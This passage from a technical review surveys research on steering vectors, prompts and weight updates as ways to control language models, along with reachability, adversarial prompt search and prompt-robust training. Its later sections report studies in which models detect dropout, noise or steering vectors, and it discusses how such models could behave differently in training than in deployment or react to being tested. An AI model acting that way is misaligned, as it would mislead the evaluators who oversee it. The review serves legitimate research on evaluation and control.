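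An attention head returns a weighted average of values. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and all other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 1. The output is (1 × 2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.2. Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value 6 changes the output to (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 1)/8 = 3. We can get the same output without the prompt token by giving the question's last token the combined weight of both tokens, 1 + 3 = 4, and their weighted average value, (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5. The output is then (4 × 5 + 4 × 1)/8 = 3.

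A steering vector can produce this stand-in if it can set the token's weight and value separately. Zhu and Zhu therefore assume that there is a direction z with

W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

where W_V and W_K are the matrices that produce values and keys, and q is the query of the position that attends to the token. Moving the activation along z changes the token's weight but not its value. In the example, one could move the activation three quarters of the way towards the prompt token's, which gives the right value, and then along z until the weight is right.

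The match may fail for a different query. If another position gives the question token and the prompt token a weight of 2 each, the stand-in would need a value of 4, but its value is still 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match holds after any change in the query that is perpendicular to two directions: the difference between the keys of the prompt token and the question token, and the change that steering makes to the key. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, the query can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error is at most a constant times the distance from this set of safe changes. Adding more prompt tokens or steering more tokens can shrink the set.

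Measurements in OLMo 3 7B followed the same pattern, even though the proof leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions. The error was close to zero inside the safe set, grew with distance from it, and was generally larger with more tokens.

The theorem covers one head in one layer and holds all other activations fixed. The steering vector depends on the question, the prompt token and the query. In a full model, a prompt token changes the activations of later tokens at every layer, and all the heads in a layer receive the same steered activation. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that a steering vector can replace a prompt throughout the model.

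### Steering only the start of a reply

A prompt comes before the reply but influances all of it, so Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering could also stop early and still affect the whole reply. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a vector at the final prompt token, and sometimes at the first few tokens of the reply, then generates the rest without steering. They used existing steering methods with difference-of-means vectors, not the vectors constructed in the theorem, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't explain its results.

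The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, putting a final mathematical answer in a box, and giving that answer in plain text. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, with less damage to general knowledge or mathematics. In some cases, steering every token gave stronger control. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was better for refusals and plain-text answers. Prompting probably worked less well for plain-text answers than for boxed ones because the models already tend to box their answers, and an instruction alone may not overcome that tendency.

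A shorter intervention may need to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derived the strength at which steering one position best approximates weaker steering at many positions:

β = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (attention weight on the single position)

Here λ is the strength used at each position. With 128 positions, λ = 0.1 and equal attention to each position, β is 12.8. The formula assumes that steering hardly changes the attention weights. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by the formula had the lowest average error in the attention output among the strengths tested. However, the strength that best matches full steering may also reproduce full steering's side effects.

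Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't show how the effect lasts after steering stops. For refusals, the text already generated may be enough to sustain it. In one example the steered model wrote "Sorry", and an unsteered model would probably also continue from that word with a refusal. The format of a final answer is harder to explain this way, because the reasoning before it may never mention the format. Later tokens can still attend to the altered activation, so that activation could carry the effect.

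One could distinguish the two explanations by giving the reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and letting it write the final answer. If the copy mostly used the intended format, the text alone would be enough to produce the effect. If it went back to its usual format, the altered activations must have contributed.

### Imitating a prompt token by token

The method in *Steer Like the LLM*, whose all-layer version did well in the earlier comparison with prompting, starts by running the same reply with and without an instruction and subtracting the activations at each token to measure the instruction's effect. A constant steering vector could reproduce these differences only if they were the same at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, an instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all.

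The method therefore keeps one direction z in each layer but learns how far to move each token:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z

The strength depends on the token's own activation h through the learned values w and c, and α adjusts it overall. In the version closest to prompting, training minimises the squared distance between the steered and prompted activations.

The table covers three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how clearly they showed each trait. The comparison uses each steering method at the strength where its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

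| Method | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 30.2 |
| Learned constant vector, one layer | 50.1 |
| Learned strength for each token, one layer | 74.7 |
| Learned constant vectors, all layers | 91.3 |
| Learned strength for each token, all layers | 96.4 |
| Prompting | 95.7 |

Varying the strength helped a lot when steering acted at one layer, but constant vectors at every layer closed most of the gap even without varying strength. They also brought the activations fairly close to the prompted ones, so later layers can apparently redistribute a constant change.

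The all-layer method can closely match the activations that a prompt produces. In a test of sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, it came closer to those activations from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

One direction per layer was not enough for every instruction. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of formatting instructions when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. Part of this gap comes from instructions that include a number, such as a request for three sections, because a single vector for "use sections" can't specify how many. When these instructions were excluded, the all-layer steering method trained to reproduce the text of prompted replies beat prompting in three of four models. But for several types of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's effect involved more than one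 direction.

These results are consistent with Prefix Steering. A prompt can change activations throughout a reply because later tokens attend back to it, and they can attend back to a steered token too. Subtracting the activations without Prefix Steering from those with it, on the same text, would show whether its later effects resemble those of a prompt.

### Writing a context as a weight change

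The effect of a context can also be written as a change to the weights, although the real weights stay frozen. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a short derivation. For one token, let a be the output of attention without the context and a_C the output with it. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward block that follows. To reproduce the effect of the context from a alone, we need a matrix ΔW that satisfies

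(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

One solution is

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa = ‖a‖². This matrix has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single direction. It is also the smallest matrix that satisfies the equation, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and the context changes one token's attention output from a = (1, 0) to a_C = (1, 2). Then ΔW turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), and adding this to W's output, (1, 0), gives (1, 2). Now suppose the context changes another token's attention output from (0, 1) to (3, 1). The same ΔW has no effect on that token because (0, 1) is perpendicular to (1, 0), so in general each token needs its own update.

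The residual connection also carries the difference a_C − a past the feed-forward block. Adding that difference to the block's output bias reproduces this effect. Dherin and colleagues point out that the context then acts partly like a low-rank weight edit and partly like a steering vector.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to other token positions and later blocks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models such as Gemma and Llama, which don't have the bias terms that the original proof needs. In the second paper's test, Gemma 3 generated text without any context, using weights that were recalculated in every layer for each new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, it always chose the same token as the unmodified model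 with the context. In a 16-bit format, agreement was 87.5%, and a numerically more stable version of the update raised it to 100%.

This equivalence is exact, but it reveals little about how a model uses its context. Calculating the update requires first running the model with the context to get a_C. The formula also holds for untrained weights, for contexts that contain nothing to learn, and for recurrent layers in place of attention. It would even turn a small rounding error in attention's output into a weight update. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never performs it. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many other updates would give the same output, and that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

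Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes produced by a growing context as steps of gradient descent. As they acknowledge, any sequence of weight changes can be written this way with a suitable loss for each step. Their linear regression experiment is more informative. The implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error similarly. This supports a link with learning in small transformers trained for that task, but not in ordinary language models.

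### One weight change for every token

A reusable weight change would have to work for all tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the vector and matrix that best approximate the separate updates. If the context shifts attention's output by δᵢ at token i, the best single vector is the average of the δᵢ. The best matrix M minimises

Σ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

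and their theorem gives the solution:

M = (Σ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The solution is unique if the vectors aᵢ span the whole space. In the two-number example, one matrix can turn (1, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into (3, 0), so it is right for both tokens. The average of (0, 2) and (3, 0) is (1.5, 1), which is wrong for both. But the matrix must also turn (1, 1) into (3, 2), so if the context has no effect on a third token with a = (1, 1), no matrix is right for all three.

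The theorem therefore gives the best approximation but doesn't show that it is a good one. Mazzawi and colleagues also say their result justifies difference-of-means steering, but an average minimises squared error for any set of vectors, even vectors with nothing in common.

They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B by removing the instruction or information from the prompt and changing the weights instead.

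| Task | Accuracy with the context | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 32 new dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

When the researchers reworded the dictionary questions, accuracy with the changed weights fell from 91% to 42.7%. They attribute this to overfitting. The matrix was fitted to activations from one set of wordings, and other wordings produce different ones. The translation and capital tests used only five or ten short examples, probably too few tokens to span the layer's dimensions. In that case, many matrices fit the examples equally well but can produce different outputs on new text.

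### Steering and fine-tuning

Adding a constant vector to a linear layer's output is exactly the same as changing the layer's bias, as Xu and colleagues point out. Changing the layer's weights by ΔW instead adds ΔW h, which depends on the input h. A constant vector can't reproduce that for all inputs, but some steering methods calculate a different change for each activation.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this more flexible kind of steering with fine-tuning. For small changes, the two have closely related effects on a feed-forward block, provided the steering is applied after the block. But the paper proves that each can express functions the other can't.

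Suppose a block takes a number x and returns x + F(x), where F(x) = max(0, x). Its output has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones. Fine-tuning the weights applied to F(x) gives x + αF(x), which leaves the slope for negative inputs at 1. Steering that rescales the whole output gives β(x + F(x)), so the slope for positive inputs is always twice the slope for negative ones. Neither method alone can produce slopes of 0.5 and 3, but the two together can, with β = 0.5 and α = 5.

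This limit applies to one block with F held fixed. Fine-tuning can also change F or other layers, and many tasks may not need separate control of the two terms. In tests, steering after each block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training a number of values equal to 0.04% of the model's weight count. Combining steering with weight changes improved on either alone by up to 3.8%, which suggests the difference between them matters for some tasks.

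### A common mechanism or matching outputs?

Most of these results show matching outputs under restricted conditions:

| What matches | What the match requires | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of an answer | Effects that add in log odds, and moderate steering | Very strong steering, and models that don't respond to the vector |
| One attention head's output | Other activations held fixed, and a vector built for the query | Queries outside the safe set |
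| Layer outputs for one token | A run with the context, and a new update for each token | A single update for all tokens |

The weight-update results would hold whatever the mechanism, so they can't show that prompting and fine-tuning work the same way. The attention theorem shows that steering could have the same effect as a prompt token in one attention head, but ordinary steering vectors are computed by averaging activations, not by the theorem's construction.

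A stronger claim in the belief model is that examples and steering both move activations along the direction for a concept. An exploratory experiment by Bigelow and colleagues counts against the simplest version, in which one fixed direction represents the concept in every context. They built steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples. Adding the first example made the vector much less similar to the one built without examples, and the vectors built with examples steered less effectively when all were scaled to the same length. If the direction were fixed, the vectors should have stayed similar, unless the examples also added unrelated differences.

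*Steer Like the LLM* provides the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Its steered activations came close to the prompted ones through much of the network, so for some traits a prompt and an activation change can lead to similar internal states as well as similar replies. But the method was trained to produce that match, so ordinary steering may still work differently.

A direct test would measure how far activations move along a steering vector as examples are added to the prompt, then fix that component at the value it has when the prompt contains no examples. If the examples no longer affected the answer, their effect would depend on the same direction as steering. If they still affected it, the examples and steering would work through at least partly separate mechanisms.

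## What sensitivity means for controlling a model

To control a model, a person has to get a particular response in every conversation where they need it. A sensitive model's output may change with everything the person tries and still never be the response they want.

### Reachability and controllability

Two terms from control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and cruise control, make this difference precise. The reachable set of a starting text is the set of all outputs that permitted prompts can produce from it. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if the reachable set of every starting text includes all of them.

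Suppose a toy model always answers with a letter from A to E, and the user has three prompts to choose from:

| Starting text | No prompt | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | C | D | E |
| Second | B | A | C | D |

Every prompt changes the answer, so this model is as sensitive as possible if sensitivity means the share of answers that change. But the prompts can produce only C, D and E from the first text and only A, C and D from the second, so the model is controllable only on C and D, the answers both texts allow. Even then, the user has to know which text the model was given, because producing C takes prompt 1 with one text and prompt 2 with the other.

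High sensitivity can also make control harder. Suppose an output moves ten times as far as its input, and a user can change the input only in steps of 0.1. The output then moves in steps of 1, so the user can't move it by 0.5. Text also changes in steps, because there is no token halfway between two others. Steering strength can vary continuously, but near a tipping point a slightly wrong strength can produce the wrong answer.

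### What a search can reach

In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues made an early attempt to apply these ideas to language models. They defined a meaning as a group of equivalent sentences and argued, from assumptions about well-trained models, that suitable prompts can bring a chatbot to any meaning. They concluded that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot, but its designers can add safeguards to keep it out of undesirable states.

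Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, proved a limit on what a prompt can do in a single self-attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average, which they split into a part from the fixed text and a part from the prompt. If the fixed text's part points partly away from the target, the prompt's part has to cancel the difference. Let Y⊥ be the component of the unprompted output that is perpendicular to the target. A prompt of k tokens can't produce the target if

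‖Y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σM / g

Here g is the total attention weight of the fixed text before normalisation, e^α is the maximum weight of one prompt token, and σM is the maximum length of its value vector.

Suppose g = 20, e^α = 4 and σM = 2, so γ = 0.4. If Y⊥ has length 1, no prompt of one or two tokens can produce the target, because kγ is only 0.4 or 0.8. Three tokens might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The limit may be very loose in practice, because e^α grows exponentially with the size of the weights and token vectors. At α = 10, e^α would be about 22,000, and the theorem would rule out almost nothing.

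Bhargava and colleagues also tested how well short prompts could control the next token in three whole models (Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B). They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and used a program to search for a prompt that, when placed before the passage, made a chosen token the most likely to come next. With at most ten prompt tokens, they could make the passage's true next token the most likely more than 97% of the time. They succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were already most likely without the prompt. In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

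The search succeeded less often when targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, reaching 46% of them in Falcon-7B. For the targets it reached, the length of prompt required had little to do with how unlikely the token had originally been. The other 54% may be unreachable, or the search may have missed prompts that work. Controlling one token also gives only limited control over the output, because the model could continue in many ways after it.

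### What ordinary requests can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studied what people can get from a model by asking for it. In the main test, three small language models were asked for a story with a given level of formality, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. If the score didn't match the request, the model received an automatic message that its story was too formal or too informal, and it tried again, for up to five turns. Each dialogue began with one of many openings.

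Without solved examples in the prompt, none of the models was controllable over the full range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became controllable over the full range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Success on one task didn't predict success on another. When the task was to produce an odd or even number, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable but Gemma3-4B was not.

In a harder task, the models had to write sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters. The controllable set covered 61% of that range in Gemma3-4B, 18% in SmolLM3-3B and 7% in Qwen3-4B. One of the five examples in the prompt was wrong, which may have lowered these percentages. It listed "Stop redistribution!" as averaging 10 letters per word, but the average is 9.

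Larger models did better, at least among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. But without examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. These experiments don't show how controllable the much larger commercial models are.

One dialogue closely resembles the toy model. Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%, and it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After more feedback, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then "without delay", then back to "at once", but the score never got closer to the target than 99.62%.

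#### The sampling guarantee

Nobody can try every request, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set from a random sample. They divide the possible scores into N bins and ignore any bin that a random request would reach with probability less than p. The chance that m samples all miss a particular remaining bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, they need at least N samples and

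m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins for formality and p = δ = 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The method needs no information about the model's internals, but rarer outputs take many more samples. With eight bins and p = 0.001, the formula gives 5,073. (The paper gives 2,204 for this example, apparently because of a mix-up between natural and base-10 logarithms.)

To estimate the controllable set, they repeat the process from many starting texts and keep only the values that appear in every reachable set. They aim to find values that the model can reach from at least 90% of starting texts. With their settings for formality, this requires about 60 starting texts and 200 requests for each.

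This procedure is stricter than the 90% standard. A value that 95% of starting texts can reach has about a 5% chance of appearing in all 60 reachable sets, and one that 99% can reach has a 55% chance. In an illustration by Cheng and colleagues, three of four starting texts can reach each of several sentence lengths, which meets a 75% standard, yet none of these lengths is reachable from all four. This contradicts their statement that the estimate never leaves out a value that meets the standard.

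A value that appears in the estimate is therefore very likely to be widely reachable, but a missing value may have been unreachable from only one or two starting texts. This could explain why SmolLM3-3B didn't count as controllable even though it usually gave an odd or even number as requested.

#### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Bhargava and colleagues searched for a short prompt that works, however strange. Cheng and colleagues asked what a random request from a fixed template is likely to produce, and whether the model can produce the same outputs from nearly every starting text.

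The answers can differ enormously. Falcon has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows roughly 1.8 × 10^19 four-token prompts. If only one of them produced a certain token, a search might find it, but random sampling almost certainly wouldn't. Cheng and colleagues checked that some input could produce the formality scores they requested, including 0 and 1. Their guarantees apply only to the requests, starting texts and scoring method they chose.

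*Controllable AI* (2026) describes most of Gemma3-4B's formality range as provably unreachable without examples, even after five turns of feedback. Sampling can show that requests reaching that part of the range are rare among those sampled, but it can't prove that none exist.

Even when a model can produce every output, users may not know how to get the one they want. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, made pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1.

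### Choosing an interface

The table compares the three interfaces for someone who has to control a model.

| | Text prompt | Learned embeddings | Activation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to send text | Permission to supply embeddings, plus gradients to train them | Permission to edit hidden layers while the model runs |
| Precision | Can state details such as numbers, but wording affects the result | Can be trained closely for one task, but people can't read them | Strength is adjustable, but one vector can't specify details and may push some inputs the wrong way |
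| Persistence | As long as the text stays in the context | As long as the vectors stay in the context | As long as the program applies the change, and sometimes longer |
| Side effects | Usually small | Limited to requests that include the vectors | Less relevant or fluent text, especially at high strength |
| Who else can use it | Anyone whose text enters the context | Anyone with the same access | The operator, or anyone if the weights are public |

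Text is the most convenient way to control a model, but it is also the hardest to restrict to one person. A developer's instructions, a user's question and a retrieved web page all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. The model's sensitivity to text makes the developer's instructions work, but it also lets the question and the web page change the answer. A steering vector is easier to restrict because a user who can only send text can't add or remove it, although the user's text still changes the activations that the vector acts on.

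The main problem with steering is predicting when it will work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares a model's hidden states with and without steering over the first few generated tokens. A classifier trained on these differences predicted whether the full answer would show the intended concept. On new concepts it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each outcome equally and has a maximum of 1. A developer searching for a suitable steering strength can use these predictions to abandon unpromising attempts early, but they are not accurate enough to guarantee how any particular answer will turn out.

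None of these methods changes the model, so the developer has to apply them again every time the model runs. Training can make permanent changes, such as reducing the sensitivity that made the model hard to control.

### Training away unwanted sensitivity

Adversarial training tries to do this for image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low error L on each training image x with label y. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst permitted alteration of each image:

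minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a bold pattern identifies the class 90% of the time and a faint one identifies it 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the faint one within the permitted limit. A classifier that uses only the faint pattern scores 99% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while one that uses only the bold pattern scores 90% on both. Adversarial training pushes the classifier towards the bold pattern, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by nine percentage points.

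The drop in accuracy can be much smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, a larger network and extra training data have reduced it to about one point.

In the example, the faint pattern was real evidence about the class, so a network that ignores it loses a useful response as well as a vulnerability. But adversarially trained networks can still respond to some deliberate changes. Elsayed and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network they tested was as easy to reprogram to recognise digits as the ordinary one.

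#### Training for prompt independence

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tried to make language models less sensitive to wording by training them on several versions of each question. The gradients from different versions often conflict. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, at least two versions gave gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth.

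Sadrieh's solution was to average only the gradients that agree in sign. For each weight, the method discards the gradients closest to zero, then finds whether the positive or negative ones have the larger total, and averages those. If three versions give 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 and none of these is small enough to discard, the ordinary average is 0.1. Sadrieh's method ignores −0.3 and averages the other two, which gives 0.3.

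In the two small models tested, this roughly halved how much a question's score varied across wordings, on tasks they had not been trained on. It lowered the average score of the small Llama model but not that of the small Qwen model. The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion weights, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. Mixing all the wordings together during training gave high average scores but did not reliably reduce the variation.

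A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question shows no variation. Sadrieh therefore leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every wording, but this can lower the average variance even when the model gets worse. Suppose a model is right under three of four wordings of one question and two of four wordings of another. The average variance is 0.22. If training makes the model always wrong on the second question, only the first one counts, and the average falls to 0.19. The small Qwen model's average score didn't fall, so this effect probably isn't the main reason for its improvement, but it may account for part of the small Llama model's improvement.

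Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the small Llama model trained on mixed wordings had been especially inconsistent. The version trained with the new method gave the same answer under every wording on four of them, but on at least one it was wrong every time. Sadrieh chose these questions because the first version was inconsistent on them, so almost any other version would have looked more consistent.

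#### Keeping the responses that matter

A model that ignored its prompt would give consistent but useless answers. Sadrieh's models still distinguish between questions, because their average scores did not collapse. But Sadrieh removed wordings that changed the task, so the tests can't show whether the models became less responsive to small edits that should change the answer. One could check this by pairing each harmless rewording, which should leave the answer the same, with an edit that should change it, such as adding "not" or changing a number.

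Some training methods try to preserve this difference. CoIN, for example, moves the hidden states for different wordings of a question closer together and those for different questions further apart. In Sadrieh's comparison, simpler training on several wordings always matched or beat CoIN.

There is some evidence that removing one kind of response can weaken another. When Shapira and colleagues set selected weights to zero to make models defer less to users, the models also accepted fewer correct claims from credible sources. That experiment used pruning, so it doesn't show that training for prompt independence has the same effect.

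### Models that detect changes to their activations

Researchers often add noise or steering vectors to a model to test its behaviour. Two studies challenge the usual assumption that the model responds only to the content of the change, and not to the fact that someone has made one.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights a prompt containing two sentences. They disturbed the activations for one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. They used either Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to the activations, or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest. At suitable strengths, every model identified the disturbed sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most identified it every time.

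The researchers tested whether the disturbance drew the models towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They asked simple questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals. The disturbed sentence should be the right answer only about half the time. The models still got at least 95% of these questions right over a wide range of disturbance strengths, so such a pull can't explain the result.

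The models could also report a disturbance with no second sentence for comparison. When there was no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that left ordinary comprehension intact, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time for noise and 66% for dropout. Identifying the kind of disturbance was harder. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became better at this as the disturbance grew, and most of the other models could learn it to some extent from labelled examples in the prompt.

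These results don't necessarily conflict with activation plateaus, where random changes have little effect on the output. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer at every token of a sentence and asked the model about the disturbance, whereas the plateau experiments changed one layer, usually at one token. A change could have almost no effect on an ordinary continuation and still leave enough information for the model to answer a question about the change.

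Dropout matters for safety because developers use it during training and turn it off afterwards. A model that recognised it could in principle behave one way in training and another in deployment. But many recent models don't use dropout, and the models tested only answered direct questions about it. Fornasiere and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment, though they may not use dropout to do so.

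#### Detecting a steering vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts not used in training, the best model detected the vector 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there wasn't one. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of the vectors.

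The untrained models did much worse than the models Fornasiere and colleagues tested, but they had a harder task. The vector changed only one layer at one token, and the untrained models had to report it in their own words instead of choosing between two options. The two studies also used different models.

The trained detectors recognised vectors made by other methods only if these pointed in a similar direction to the difference-of-means vectors used in training. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64% for vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training type, and under 10% for those below 0.3.

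Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to push five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the detection training. In Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones wrote fluently and gave the wrong answer.

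The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before. The lack of resistance may therefore come partly from general damage rather than from how detection works.

#### What detection means for tests

Suppose evaluators add a vector to make a model more honest, and the model then admits to a fault. The vector may have made it more honest, or the model may have detected the change and responded to being tested. Together, the two studies show that a model can have the information it needs to respond this way, though neither shows that models do so without prompting.

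Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by also applying random vectors of the same length, which should have a similar effect if the model is only reacting to a disturbance. This control is imperfect because the trained detectors usually did not report random vectors. Evaluators can also check whether the result holds when the vector is too weak for the model to report. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. But a model may still respond to a change it doesn't report, so a result that holds at low strength is stronger evidence but not proof.

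### Why one prompt is a poor test

Tests that leave the activations alone still depend on the prompt, and benchmarks have shown that rewording changes whether a model answers correctly on a substantial minority of questions. Suppose a model answers five questions under four wordings:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
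| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The wording changes which questions the model answers correctly, even though accuracy is 60% under every wording. The model answers each of the five questions correctly under at least one wording, but only one question correctly under all of them. A test of what the model can do should therefore report close to 100%, while a test of whether users can rely on it should report 20%.

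Comparing the best wording overall with the worst doesn't reveal the problem either, because they have the same average. To measure how much variation this comparison misses, Sadrieh calculated the gap between the best and worst wording of each question, then compared the average of those gaps with the gap between the best and worst wording overall. In the table, the average gap is 0.8 and the overall gap is 0, so the overall comparison misses all the variation. In Sadrieh's experiments, it missed 54% of the variation on average, and more than 70% on some tasks.

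For safety tests, the worst wording can matter more than the average. If a model misbehaves under 5% of the wordings that people use, a test with one randomly chosen wording will miss the misbehaviour 95% of the time. Under Cheng and colleagues' formula for a single outcome, testers need 59 wordings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes that the test wordings are a fair sample of what people write. If only one wording in a million causes the misbehaviour, sampling is unlikely to find it, and testers need a search like the one Bhargava and colleagues used. A test that finds no misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers say how they chose their prompts, how many they tried and whether they searched for worse ones.
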